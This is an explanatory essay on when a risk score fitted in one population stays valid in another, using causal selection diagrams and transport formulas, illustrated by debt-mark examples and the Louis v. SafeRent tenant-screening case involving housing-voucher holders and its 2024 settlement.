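# When a risk score loses its meaning in a population with a different causal structure

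## Causal diagrams and the conditions for carrying a prediction to a new population

A risk score is a number, computed from recorded features, that ranks people by their estimated chance of an outcome such as defaulting on a loan, falling behind on rent or dying in hospital. Two people with the same record get the same score, even if their records came about differently. One applicant may have an old debt on file because her wages stopped and she could not pay, while another has the same entry because a clinic billed the wrong insurer and a collector bought the claim. If analysts built the score on people who mostly resembled the first applicant, it overestimates the second applicant's risk. In a population where most such entries come from billing mistakes, it will overestimate the risk of most people with an entry, even if it was accurate in the original population. This section explains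 what analysts need to know about two populations before they use a prediction learned in one to score people in the other.

Researchers have long discussed transfer to new populations as a question of external validity, mostly by listing what can go wrong. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) complained that the literature consisted of such "threats" and rarely stated the conditions under which a transfer is correct. They used causal diagrams to state those conditions for experimental results. The condition for a risk score, which is simpler than an experimental result, is a special case of theirs.

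### Scores, mechanisms and causal diagrams

A risk score estimates P(y|z), the share of people with recorded features z who go on to have outcome y. It is calibrated if, among people given a risk of 20%, about 20% have the outcome. The same score can be calibrated in one population and not in another. The procedure that fits P(y|z) works equally well whether the features cause the outcome, the outcome causes the features, or something else causes both. Which of these is true doesn't affect accuracy in the source population, where the model was learned, but it matters in the target population, where someone applies the model.

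A causal diagram is a graph whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. Each variable has a mechanism, the process that sets its value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim write this mechanism as a function without specifying its form, so a person drawing the diagram specifies only which causes enter each function. Most of the diagram's content is therefore in its missing arrows. If no arrow or chain of arrows runs from a debt mark to default, the person who drew the diagram is asserting that adding or deleting the mark would leave default unchanged.

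The arrows have consequences for statistics, and these follow from how paths through the graph are built. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give the usual three building blocks:

- In a chain, A → B → C, the ends are associated, and the association vanishes among people with the same value of B.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the ends are associated because they share a cause, and again holding B fixed removes the association.
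- In a collider, A → B ← C, the ends are independent, and holding B fixed *creates* an association between them.

A collider is a common effect of two variables, and conditioning on it links its causes even when they are otherwise independent. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with two independent coin tosses. Once a witness reports that at least one coin shows tails, if the first shows heads, the second must show tails. Similarly, suppose that money trouble and clerical error occur independently and that either can put a debt mark on a credit file. Among people with the mark, finding a clerical error makes money trouble less likely, because the error already accounts for the mark.

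The d-separation rule combines the chain, the fork and the collider. A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, the two are independent given the set in every distribution the diagram can generate. One can check this by eye on a small graph, without knowing any of the functions.

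The expression P(y|do(x)) stands for the share of people who would have outcome y if someone set x for everybody, as in a randomised trial. To compute it, one deletes the mechanism that normally determines x and leaves the others unchanged. It generally differs from P(y|x), the share with outcome y among people who happen to have x. A quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely, so that any two complete models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data also give the same value for the quantity. If two such models give different values, a larger sample does not help, because both would fit it too.

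### Selection diagrams and transport formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim consider a research team that has run an experiment in the source population but can only observe the target population. The team has measured the effect P(y|do(x)) in the source and wants to know P*(y|do(x)), where the star marks quantities in the target. It draws one causal diagram for both populations and adds selection nodes, written S, to make a selection diagram. An arrow from S to a variable means that the mechanism that determines that variable may differ between the populations. Moving from source to target amounts to switching the value of S, so the team has to find out where S can make a difference.

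Wherever the team leaves out a selection node (S), it assumes that a mechanism is the same in both populations. A team that had no idea what the populations share would have to point a node at every variable, and then could not carry any result from one to the other. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) point out in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* that S can represent more than a change of rates. It can also switch an arrow off, so that x affects y in one population but not in the other. The method therefore covers many differences in causal structure. It does not cover populations in which the same arrow runs in opposite directions, because a diagram that included both directions could contain a cycle.

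A quantity is transportable if source data, the available target data and the selection diagram together determine its value in the target. The simplest route goes through an S-admissible set: variables Z which, once held fixed along with x, make the outcome independent of the selection nodes in the diagram with the arrows into x removed. Suppose that Z is such a set and that the treatment does not affect it. Split the target effect by the values of Z:

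P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y|do(x), z) P*(z|do(x)).

S-admissibility allows the star to drop from the first factor, because S no longer bears on y. In the second factor the treatment drops out, because it does not affect Z. What remains is the transport formula:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z).

Reweighting combines the effect within each group in the source population with the sizes of those groups in the target population. Demographers have done this for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim added a test of when the reweighting is right, and they showed why the test is needed with three examples about a treatment tried in Los Angeles and intended for New York.

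In the first case, New Yorkers are older than Los Angeles residents, age affects how people respond to treatment, and the cities differ in nothing else that matters. Age is therefore S-admissible and the formula applies. Suppose 60% of treated younger people recover and 30% of treated older people do. If half of Los Angeles is older, the recovery rate among treated people in the trial is 45%. If 80% of New York is older, the formula gives a rate of 36% there.

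In the second example, age is unrecorded and Z is skill in the local language, which tends to rise with age but has no effect on treatment or recovery. Z is therefore a proxy, a recorded variable that stands in for an unrecorded one. The data show more highly skilled speakers in New York. New Yorkers may learn the language younger, in which case the age distributions can be identical and the trial result carries over unchanged: P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x)). Or New Yorkers may be older, in which case the result must be reweighted by age, using data that nobody has.

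Suppose, continuing the invented example, that 80% of older people and 20% of younger people in Los Angeles are highly skilled. Then 36% of the highly skilled recover under treatment, as do 54% of the rest. If 68% of New Yorkers are highly skilled, reweighting the Los Angeles results by skill predicts 42% recovery in New York. The true figure is 45% if the two cities have the same age distribution and New Yorkers learn earlier, but 36% if New Yorkers are more skilled because they are older. The adjustment fails in both cases because recovery under treatment depends on age, and New Yorkers probably differ in age from people in Los Angeles with the same skill level. The recorded data are the same in both cases, and Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one.

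In the third example Z is a biological marker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects the disease, as cholesterol lies between a drug and heart disease. The populations differ in how strongly the marker responds. The group weights now depend on the treatment, and the formula becomes

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|x).

The last factor can be estimated from observational data in the target population only because the diagram has no hidden common cause of treatment and marker. Pearl and Bareinboim relate the example to what happens after a trial shows that a marker predicts the disease well. Drug makers then look for ways to change the marker directly, and a few years later, even in the same city, the population differs from the one in which the marker was a good predictor.

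These cases are small enough to settle by inspection. For larger diagrams, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a procedure and proves it complete, meaning that it finds a formula for computing the target effect from the source experiments and target observations whenever one exists. If the procedure stops without a formula, none exists, and computing the effect would require further assumptions or other kinds of data.

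Their proof for the smallest case in which the effect of x on y cannot be carried to the target uses two models. In both, x affects y, a hidden factor U affects x and y, and S, which is 0 in the source and 1 in the target, points at y. U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x copies U unless someone intervenes. In the first model, y equals 1 when an odd number of x, U and S equal 1. In the second, y equals 1 when S equals 1 or when x and U differ. In the source, the two models are the same function, so every experiment there gives the same results under both. In the target, x always matches U if nobody intervenes, so y is always 1 under both models. But if someone sets x to 1 for everybody in the target, y equals 1 half the time in the first model and always in the second. No amount of data from experiments in the source and observation in the target could therefore distinguish the two models.

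The theorem is as strong as such results get, but it depends on the diagram being correct. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that knowing which mechanisms two populations share is harder than drawing a diagram for one. They also leave aside measurement error, small samples and doubt about the diagram, all of which are normal in practice. The theory allows every function to take any form, so an analyst willing to assume that effects add up can justify more transfers. When a result is "not transportable", its exact value can't be determined, but a useful range may still be possible. Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) derive guaranteed intervals for such cases in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*.

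### What a score needs

A lender who uses a score does not ask what would happen if someone altered the applicant's file. The lender asks how often people with this file default. So the score needs only

P*(y|z) = P(y|z),

and a selection diagram guarantees this when the recorded features Z block every path between S and Y. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, call a predictor with this property stable. There is no experiment in the picture any more, but the causal diagram is still indispensable. Pearl and Bareinboim had made that point about classifiers in 2011: the two distributions describe what each population looks like and do not show which mechanism produced the difference. They can even be identical while the mechanisms differ.

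A much milder requirement applies when the features are the causes of the outcome and the target population differs only in having more people with high-risk features (S → Z → Y). Holding Z fixed blocks the path from S to Y. More people get high scores and the average risk rises, but each score still means what it meant before. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, count it among the cases where a model carries over directly, provided the source data include the kinds of people found in the target. This condition is needed because a causal diagram can't show whether a model's predictions are accurate for people unlike any it was fitted to.

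When the causal arrow runs from outcome to feature, as from a disease to its symptoms, a change in the disease's prevalence changes P(y|z), the probability of the outcome given the feature. A patient with the same symptom is less likely to have the disease where the disease is rare. But the disease still produces the symptom at the same rate, so Bayes' rule can correct the score if the prevalence in the target population is known. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) applies the same distinctions to subgroups within a single population, so a score can fail to carry over between two groups of applicants at one bank, just as it can between two cities.

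Many recorded features are related to the outcome only because they share a hidden cause with it, and the problem is worse for these features. Suppose 30% of the source population is under financial strain (U), such as from a lost income, which the files don't record. Half of the people under strain default (Y), compared with 10% of everyone else. A debt mark (Z) appears on the files of 80% of people under strain and 10% of the others. Strain causes both the mark and the default, and the mark has no effect on default, so the diagram is a fork, Z ← U → Y. Among 1,000 people, 310 have a mark, of whom 240 are under strain and 127 default. A score fitted to this population correctly gives marked people a 41% risk of default and unmarked people a 13% risk.

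In the target, 59% of files carry a mark. Here are two ways in which that could have come about.

| Per 1,000 people | Source | Target, if marks have spread among the unstrained | Target, if strain has risen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under strain | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| Chance of a mark without strain | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Marked, under strain | 240 | 240 | 560 |
| Marked, not under strain | 70 | 350 | 30 |
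| All marked | 310 | 590 | 590 |
| Default rate, marked | 41% | 26% | 48% |
| Default rate, unmarked | 13% | 16% | 24% |
| Default rate, everyone | 22% | 22% | 38% |

If marks have spread, perhaps because collectors have begun to report small disputed bills, a marked person defaults 26% of the time and the score is far too harsh. If strain has risen, a marked person defaults 48% of the time and the score is too lenient. The lender has the complete source data and can count the marks in the target, but cannot tell from these which change has occurred. The two cases call for opposite corrections. Tightening credit when marks nearly double is right if strain has risen, but it turns away sound borrowers if marks have spread.

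If marks have spread, the selection node in the diagram points at the mark, and the path to default is S → Z ← U → Y. The mark is a collider on this path and blocks it unless we condition on the mark, which is why the overall default rate stays at 22%. The score does condition on the mark, so it opens the path. If strain has risen, the path is S → U → Y, and conditioning on the mark does not block it because the mark is not on it. Holding U fixed would block the path in both cases, so strained people default half the time whatever has happened to the marks. A lender could therefore carry over a prediction based on recorded strain, but not one based only on the mark.

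The source data also cannot rule out that the mark causes the strain, by raising what a person pays for credit or by making them lose a flat. The diagram is then a chain, Z → U → Y, which fits the source figures exactly as well as the fork does, even if the analyst has measured strain. Under the chain, a rise in marks to 59% is plain covariate shift, so marked people still default at 41% and the overall default rate rises to 30%. The same record of marks in the target is therefore compatible with a default rate among marked people of 26%, 41% or 48%, and anyone who applies the old score unchanged is in effect assuming 41% without an argument for it.

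Subbaswamy and colleagues give a medical example with the same causal structure. Smoking, which is not recorded in the data, raises the risk of lung cancer, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease. Hospitals differ in how freely they prescribe it. Aspirin use is therefore a collider, affected by both smoking and prescribing habits. A model that predicts lung cancer from aspirin use and chest pain opens the path from prescribing habits through smoking to cancer, so its predictions shift with the hospital's habits. Using chest pain alone also opens this path, because aspirin relieves chest pain, making it a descendant of the collider. The only stable set of features is the empty set, and a model with no features predicts the same base rate for everyone.

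Their remedy is to treat aspirin as though someone had assigned it. This cuts the arrows into aspirin and keeps those leading out, so the model can still account for the possibility that a patient on aspirin has cancer but feels little pain. The resulting predictor does better than one that uses no variables. The remedy doesn't improve predictions from the debt mark, because the mark has no effects on default and the model therefore predicts 22% for everyone. That figure is right on average if marks have spread, but it can't be used to rank applicants.

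Keeping only stable or causal features discards predictive information, and there is evidence that this loss can outweigh the benefit. In Nastl and Hardt's benchmark of 16 real tabular datasets, models using every available feature did better than models restricted to causal ones, both in the population they were trained on and outside it. Reddy and colleagues explain this result by arguing that hidden causes are common and differ from place to place, and that extra features, whether or not they are causal, serve as partial proxies for them. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature inside every environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downward because environments with high values of the feature have a different level of the hidden cause. Adding a proxy for that cause improved the predictions.

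This is a good reason not to discard a feature just because it doesn't cause the outcome. But it doesn't make the debt mark safe to use, because the benchmark compares overall accuracy. A feature can make a model more accurate across a whole population while the model still gives the wrong risk to people who have that feature for an unusual reason. A second recorded variable more closely related to strain, such as recent income, would help the lender.

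### Where two populations can differ

To apply these conditions, an analyst has to specify where the selection nodes go in the causal diagram. For a risk score, four places are worth checking, and they require different repairs.

The process that produces a feature may differ between populations. The spread of debt marks is one example, and medicine has many. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) note in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* that a hospital record depends on the patient's disease, but also on which tests the staff ordered and when, the instruments they used, and billing incentives. Clinicians order many tests because they already suspect something, so the existence of a result is informative in a way that varies with local habit. A flexible model will learn the habit along with the disease. Lasko and colleagues doubt that any recorded clinical variable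 is fully stable across sites, and warn that removing every unstable pattern could ruin a model's performance.

The outcome may have different causes in the new population, or the same causes in different amounts, as when strain rises. For diagnosis from images, Castro and colleagues distinguish two cases. If a disease is more common but looks the same, knowing its prevalence is enough to correct the model. If the disease shows up differently in the body, correcting the model requires strong assumptions about how. These cases can be hard to tell apart, and it can be just as hard to tell a real difference in risk from one created by who enters the data. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) give examples of the latter problem in *No Fair Lunch*. Age is associated with Alzheimer's disease in brain scans because it is a risk factor, and a model should use it. Race may be associated with biopsy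 results in skin images because some patients have trouble reaching a dermatologist, which makes the patients in the data unrepresentative. Jones and colleagues argue that observational data alone do not distinguish the two structures, though the association with age should persist in a new clinic and the association with race may not.

The label, the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict, may differ between populations. Two institutions can apply different criteria to the same condition, or record something that only tends to accompany it. P(y|z) can then change even if the people are the same in every respect, because y is defined differently under the same name. Castro and colleagues see no general statistical fix for this and suggest reconciling the labels or redoing some of them by hand. The label can also fail to match the outcome people care about in the source population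 itself. Ordinary accuracy checks will miss this because they compare predictions with the same faulty label.

Finally, a treatment may lie on the causal path from the features to the outcome. If staff give extra care to patients with alarming records, the data show outcomes under that care, and a feature that signals grave danger can be associated with good outcomes. The diagram has an arrow from feature to treatment and another from treatment to outcome, and the selection node points at the treatment. Lasko and colleagues describe the usual mistake as applying a model to the wrong question, where someone reads an estimate of how patients fare under customary treatment as an estimate of how they would fare without it. The score's user can cause the change of population by withdrawing care from patients with low scores, when that care is the reason their scores are low.

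## Tenant scores and renters with housing vouchers

A housing voucher changes how a landlord gets paid, so a score fitted to renters without vouchers can be wrong for renters who have one, even when their credit files are completely accurate. In a selection diagram, this difference belongs at the mechanism that produces the outcome, and adjusting the features cannot remove it.

Two renters in Massachusetts, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, raised the question in federal court in May 2022, in *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*. SafeRent settled before trial, and no court has compared its score with rent records. Most of what the public knows about the score comes from the plaintiffs' allegations.

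### How the SafeRent score worked

SafeRent Solutions, formerly CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, sells tenant-screening reports to landlords. Lawyers from the National Consumer Law Center (2022) and two other legal teams described its score in the plaintiffs' amended complaint, relying largely on the company's own marketing. The Registry ScorePLUS algorithm combined credit-bureau data, bankruptcies, past-due accounts, payment performance and eviction history into a number between 200 and 800, with higher numbers for applicants the company expected to be better tenants. The company told landlords that it weighted the factors by how well they predicted "lease performance", and that people with high scores pay on time, look after the property and stay longer. According to the plaintiffs, it did not disclose the weights or the specific sources of its data.

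Landlords chose a minimum score in consultation with SafeRent. A landlord might accept everyone at 500 or above, reject everyone below 450, and accept those in between on conditions, usually a larger deposit. Landlords could not change the algorithm, and the plaintiffs allege that the report gave landlords a decision without the credit details behind it. A representative of one property that used the score wrote of rejected applicants, "We do not know why they were denied", beyond the fact that their scores were too low.

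The plaintiffs allege that credit files leave out income and savings and rarely contain a full rent history, because they consist mostly of loan accounts. They also allege that SafeRent gave no weight to vouchers, although a voucher pays most of the rent.

Louis had a voucher that covered about 69% of her rent. In May 2021 Metropolitan Management Group rejected her application for a flat in Malden because of her score. She offered references from two landlords to show that she had paid on time or early for at least 16 years. The company replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the screening. Louis says she then had to take a flat that cost $200 a month more, in an area with more crime.

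Douglas, who was 65, had a voucher that covered about 57% of her rent. Another landlord, Corcoran Management Company, turned her down over her credit history and an eviction record. She explained that the landlord who evicted her had wanted the flat for a relative, and that she had more than 26 years of good history with a different landlord. Such an eviction can look much the same on a screening report as one for unpaid rent. Corcoran accepted her after a local housing group took up her appeal, and the complaint states that she has paid on time since.

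### What a voucher changes

Under the federal Housing Choice Voucher programme, often called Section 8, a local housing authority pays part of the rent directly to the landlord. The tenant generally pays 30% of the household's adjusted income, and the authority pays the rest up to a local ceiling called the payment standard. Tenants who choose a more expensive flat pay more, within limits. When a tenant's income falls, the tenant's share falls and the authority's share rises.

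Suppose a household with an adjusted income of $1,400 a month rents a flat for $1,580. With a voucher, it pays $420 and the housing authority pays $1,160. If its income halves, the household owes $210 and the authority pays $1,370 once the authority has recalculated their shares. A household without a voucher would still owe $1,580, more than twice its new income.

For an unsubsidised renter, the simplest causal diagram is the fork from the debt-mark example, with missed rent in place of default: credit record ← strain → missed rent. A voucher keeps both arrows but weakens the effect of strain on missed rent, because the tenant's rent bill falls as strain grows. The selection node, S, therefore points directly at missed rent, and holding the credit record fixed cannot block that arrow.

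Analysts can't correct the score by reweighting, because the risk within each credit group may have changed. The invented figures below show two ways voucher holders might behave.

| | Unsubsidised renters | Voucher holders, if vouchers cut missed rent to a quarter | Voucher holders, if vouchers make no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with poor credit | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Miss rent, good credit | 5% | 1.25% | 5% |
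| Miss rent, poor credit | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Miss rent, everyone | 9.5% | 3.9% | 15.5% |

An analyst who takes the risks from unsubsidised renters and reweights them to match voucher holders' credit records gets a missed-rent rate of 15.5%, whether or not vouchers affect payment. That estimate is right if vouchers make no difference. If vouchers cut missed rent to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, the true rate is 3.9%, and the reweighted estimate is further from it than the uncorrected 9.5%. Only records of whether voucher holders paid their rent can show which case holds, because even the credit files of every voucher holder in the country would be consistent with both.

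A score that includes the tenant's own share of the rent as a feature also needs outcomes from voucher holders. If a voucher affected payment only through the size of that share, holding the share fixed would block the path from S. But without voucher holders' outcomes, the model would need to learn from unsubsidised renters who owe as little as voucher holders do and whose rent falls when they lose a job, and ordinary leases produce hardly any such renters.

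### How much rent is at risk

A voucher also limits what the landlord can lose if the tenant doesn't pay. In Massachusetts in 2021, housing authorities paid landlords an average of $1,159 a month per voucher, and tenants spent an average of $423 a month on rent and utilities, according to federal figures cited by the National Consumer Law Center. The authorities paid about 73% of the total.

If an applicant has a 20% chance of not paying in a given month, the expected loss is about $316 when the whole $1,582 is at risk, but about $85 when only the tenant's $423 share is. While the voucher stays in force, a tenant who pays nothing costs the landlord at most $423 a month in missed rent, whatever their credit record. The actual maximum is lower because part of the $423 goes to utilities.

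A landlord would lose $316 a month from the average voucher holder only if that tenant failed to pay about three months in four. A landlord who accepts unsubsidised tenants with up to a 20% risk therefore has very little reason, based on missed rent alone, to turn voucher holders away. Even if vouchers did not affect the chance of missing a payment and the score ranked voucher holders perfectly among themselves, the minimum score would still be too high for them.

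Individual tenants differ from the averages. Douglas's voucher covered 57% of her rent, leaving 43% at risk, while 31% of Louis's rent was at risk. A landlord who knew these percentages could work out a separate minimum for each applicant, but a score that leaves out the voucher doesn't help with this.

### Voucher holders absent from the data, or present and unmarked

The size of the error in a voucher holder's risk score also depends on whose records SafeRent used to fit the model. The two possible situations need different fixes.

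If the data covered only unsubsidised renters, the score estimates how often people with a given credit record miss rent when they have no voucher. Applying it to voucher holders is extrapolation. To check whether the score works for them, SafeRent or its customers would have to start tracking voucher holders' payments. Some of those tenants would need to have low scores, or the new data would leave out the people landlords now reject.

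If voucher holders were in the data but no field marked them, the fitted risk at each credit record z is an average over the two groups:

P(y|z) = P(y|z, voucher) P(voucher|z) + P(y|z, no voucher) P(no voucher|z).

Suppose that at some credit record 20% of unsubsidised renters and 5% of voucher holders miss rent, and that one renter in ten with that record has a voucher. The model gives everyone with that record a risk of 18.5%, which is correct on average, so an ordinary calibration check would find nothing wrong. But the score is nearly four times the true risk for voucher holders and a little too low for everyone else. In a building where half the renters with that record have vouchers, the true average is 12.5%, so the score is too high for the building as a whole. The model is easier to fix here because the outcomes already exist. Someone has to match the rent records to the housing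 authorities' lists and refit the model with the voucher as a feature.

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) gives some indirect evidence of which situation applied. To find the people owed money, SafeRent had to export contact details for every Massachusetts applicant for whom it had recommended a refusal or conditions. Claimants then had to supply either proof of a voucher or a sworn statement with permission to ask the housing agency. SafeRent probably would not have needed this procedure if its files had shown who had a voucher. It therefore seems that voucher holders were not marked in its records of the applicants it scored, and any in the training data were probably not marked either.

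The agreement also lists "affordable", "market" and "no-credit" versions of the score. SafeRent may therefore have fitted or adjusted the "affordable" version for subsidised housing, though the agreement doesn't describe the data used to develop any of them.

### What the defendants disputed

SafeRent Solutions (2022) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that credit history still matters when an applicant has a voucher. Voucher holders still owe part of the rent, and SafeRent cited a New Jersey appeals court that found it reasonable for a landlord to expect an applicant with poor credit to avoid paying rent. Housing authorities can excuse a household in hardship from the minimum rent, but the household has to ask in time and the authority has to agree. In a 2014 case from Somerville, Massachusetts, a tenant had not asked, and the court held that the authority didn't have to waive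 the minimum rent. SafeRent also relied on a Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) handbook that permits owners of subsidised housing to check credit and reject applicants with a poor history. The Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), a screening industry group, supported the company in its *Memorandum in Support of Defendant SafeRent Solutions, LLC's Motion to Dismiss* (2023).

These points have some merit, because the calculation above covers only missed rent. A landlord also loses money when a tenant damages the flat, breaks the lease or has to be taken to court, and a voucher does not reduce those costs. If a failed tenancy costs $3,000 in repairs and legal fees, a 20% chance of failure means an expected loss of $600 with or without a voucher. SafeRent marketed its score as a guide to how well tenants care for the property and how long they stay, as well as whether they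 pay, so it could help landlords assess voucher holders even if their rent were perfectly safe. However, SafeRent's brief gives no figures on whether a credit record predicts damage. The complaint's figures on length of stay favour voucher holders. It gives the average tenancy of a Massachusetts voucher holder as more than 21 years, though its estimate that 7% of them move in a year suggests closer to 14.

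The plaintiffs had shown that people with low incomes tend to have low credit scores, and asked the court to infer the same of voucher holders. SafeRent's best statistical argument was that housing authorities may refuse vouchers to people with poor credit, so voucher holders may have better credit records than low-income people in general. PRRAC (2023), a research group on poverty and race, describes how authorities check applicants' income, family size, citizenship status and background, and may add their own screening criteria. SafeRent's objection is sound, but it also applies to its score, because a risk estimate learned from other renters can't be assumed to hold for voucher holders without further evidence.

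In a statement filed in January 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) argued that the Fair Housing Act can apply to screening companies and rejected the defendants' account of what plaintiffs must plead.

### The July 2023 ruling

District Judge Angel Kelley allowed most of the case to proceed in *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023). A judge at that stage must accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so she decided which claims were legally plausible and made no finding about how well the score predicts anything.

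The claims under the federal Fair Housing Act survived against both SafeRent and Metropolitan. So did the claims under chapter 151B, the Massachusetts anti-discrimination law, which bars discrimination by race and against people who receive housing assistance. SafeRent had argued that landlords make the decisions and that it only supplies information. Kelley replied that the Act addresses the results of conduct, and that on the facts alleged the company effectively controlled who got a flat. Under the state law, it was enough that SafeRent might have aided a violation.

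These were disparate-impact claims, which challenge a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. The plaintiffs cited median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. Metropolitan objected that such figures "say nothing about the actual people who applied to rent" at its properties. Judge Kelley held that it was enough for a complaint to infer that if low credit scores lead to refusals, groups with lower scores will be refused more often. The judge added that this risk is greater when a policy ignores how a voucher improves a tenant's ability to pay.

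Kelley dismissed the claims under chapter 93A, the state's consumer-protection law, which generally requires egregious conduct. The plaintiffs had alleged nothing to suggest that SafeRent acted immorally or unscrupulously in creating and selling the score.

A score can misstate risk without producing a racial disparity, or the reverse. Suppose voucher holders and other renters had identical credit records in every racial group. Credit history would then create no disparity for the plaintiffs to cite, but the score could still overstate every voucher holder's risk. In a disparate-impact case, the change in the outcome mechanism matters mainly when the defendant has to justify the practice, because a company can hardly defend a disparity as necessary for accurate prediction if the predictions are wrong for the people concerned. *Louis* ended before the parties reached that stage.

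### Evidence on voucher holders' credit and payment

In *Louis*, the plaintiffs' main evidence that people who miss debt payments may still pay their rent was a 2019 Federal Reserve survey. Among people who expected to put off at least one bill, 45% expected to put off a credit card bill and 23% their rent or mortgage. Among all adults, the figures were 7% and 4%. People in financial difficulty seem to pay for housing first, so a missed card payment is weak evidence of missed rent. But the survey covered the general population, so it can't show how vouchers change this relationship.

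Gade and Hangen (2025), in *Choice denied*, studied voucher holders more directly to find out how many would fail the tests that landlords commonly apply. According to Harati (2025), in *Researchers Assess Impact of Tenant Screening Practices on Housing Choice Voucher Holders*, they collected more than 1,200 screening documents from property-management websites and applied the criteria to households in the Survey of Consumer Finances, a national survey of household income and debt. They divided renters into those who already had a subsidy, those who were eligible for a voucher but didn't have one, and those who were not eligible. They treated the second group as new voucher holders.

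| Estimated share who would fail | Current voucher holders | Eligible, treated as new holders | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria together | 10.3% | 8.5% | 45.3% |
| Rent-to-income test alone | under 1% | under 1% | 39% |
| Minimum credit score alone | 6.3% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Late payments alone | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The large gap in the first row comes almost entirely from the second row, where the result follows from So and colleagues' assumption that landlords would count the voucher. The voucher holds the tenant's rent to 30% of income. If landlords instead compared a poor household's income with the full rent, many more voucher holders would fail. Under the study's assumption, landlords would still turn away about one in ten voucher holders, mostly over credit scores, bankruptcies and debt.

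The credit-score row gives SafeRent some support. By these estimates, current voucher holders fail a minimum credit score only slightly more often than renters who don't qualify for a subsidy, a much smaller difference than the complaint's figures on low-income areas suggest. The row doesn't measure whether the same credit record carries the same risk in both groups.

Some landlords also require tenants to have a fixed amount, commonly $800 a month, left over after rent and debt payments. So and colleagues estimated that 28.4% of voucher holders and 50.5% of eligible renters would fall short of that. The effect of a changed mechanism is easier to see here than with the credit score. Landlords care about spare cash because it lets tenants keep paying the same rent after losing income. A voucher lowers a tenant's share of the rent when their income falls, so a voucher holder needs less spare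 cash to be equally likely to keep paying.

The survey that So and colleagues used doesn't separate voucher holders from residents of public housing, so the first column mixes them. Their study also modelled only rejection, so it estimates how many voucher holders would fail the usual criteria, but not how many of those would have missed rent.

Validating a score would require that second number, but neither the study nor the main filings in *Louis* contain it. The filings offer two personal histories, both favourable and both chosen by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Landlords know which tenants paid their share and housing authorities know who has a voucher, so the information is split between them. Even combined, it would be incomplete, because a landlord never learns how a rejected applicant would have paid. Harati reports a proposal that HUD track voucher holders' housing searches and the reasons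 for refusals. In a 2024 review of voucher discrimination, Galvez and Knudsen also call for more research on why landlords reject vouchers. Either effort would show why landlords refuse, but someone would have to follow tenants after they move in to judge whether the refusals are justified.

### The settlement

SafeRent agreed in March 2024 to settle for up to $2.275 million, with $1.175 million going to a fund for class members and administrative costs and up to $1.1 million to the plaintiffs' lawyers. The class members were Massachusetts voucher holders who had been refused housing because of their SafeRent scores. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts approved the settlement on 20 November 2024 (*Final Approval Order*, 2024). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*, the judge awarded the lawyers the full $1.1 million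 and Louis and Douglas $10,000 each on the same day. SafeRent admitted no fault and told Fortune (2024) that it "continues to believe the SRS Scores comply with all applicable laws" and that litigation is slow and expensive.

SafeRent's changes in practice matter more for the question of transfer. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release*, for five years a landlord who uses the "affordable" model gets a report with the underlying information but no tenant score and no recommendation based on one. SafeRent provides a "market" or "no-credit" score only if the landlord certifies that the applicant does not currently receive a voucher. It may provide one for a voucher holder only if the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil-rights organisation, or another agreed body has found the score valid for voucher holders.

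The certification in effect identifies voucher holders, and the validation clause forbids applying the score to them without evidence from their own population. The restriction also covers the "no-credit" version. The plaintiffs had argued mainly about credit history, but if a voucher changes the outcome mechanism, a score built from other features needs checking just as much. The agreement lets the validating body decide what "valid" means. It would be easier to show that the scores rank voucher holders in the right order than to show that the predicted risks are correct, but only correct predicted risks would justify using the same minimum score for everyone.

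The restriction has a large gap, because SafeRent may still pass on an ordinary credit score from another company, such as a FICO score, as long as it names the source. Lenders use such scores to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind on a debt. A landlord who can no longer see a tenant score may turn to a credit score, which has even less to do with rent and which nobody has validated for voucher holders either. SafeRent also has no duty to investigate whether a landlord's certification is true.

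### The law in late 2026

The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination by race, national origin and several other characteristics, but not by voucher status. A voucher holder who challenges a tenant score under federal law therefore has to show something like a racial disparity, as Louis and Douglas did. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, but that plaintiffs must show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity.

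Federal agencies have become less likely to bring such claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them, in Executive Order 14281, to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order doesn't amend the Act, and renters can still sue themselves. In its 2023 statement in *Louis*, the government argued for the broader reading of the Act, but a renter who sues today can't count on similar support. HUD has not tightened its screening rules either. In January 2026 Baumel (2026), writing about applicants with criminal records, was still urging the department to revive a version of a 2024 proposal to require individual assessments for public housing and vouchers.

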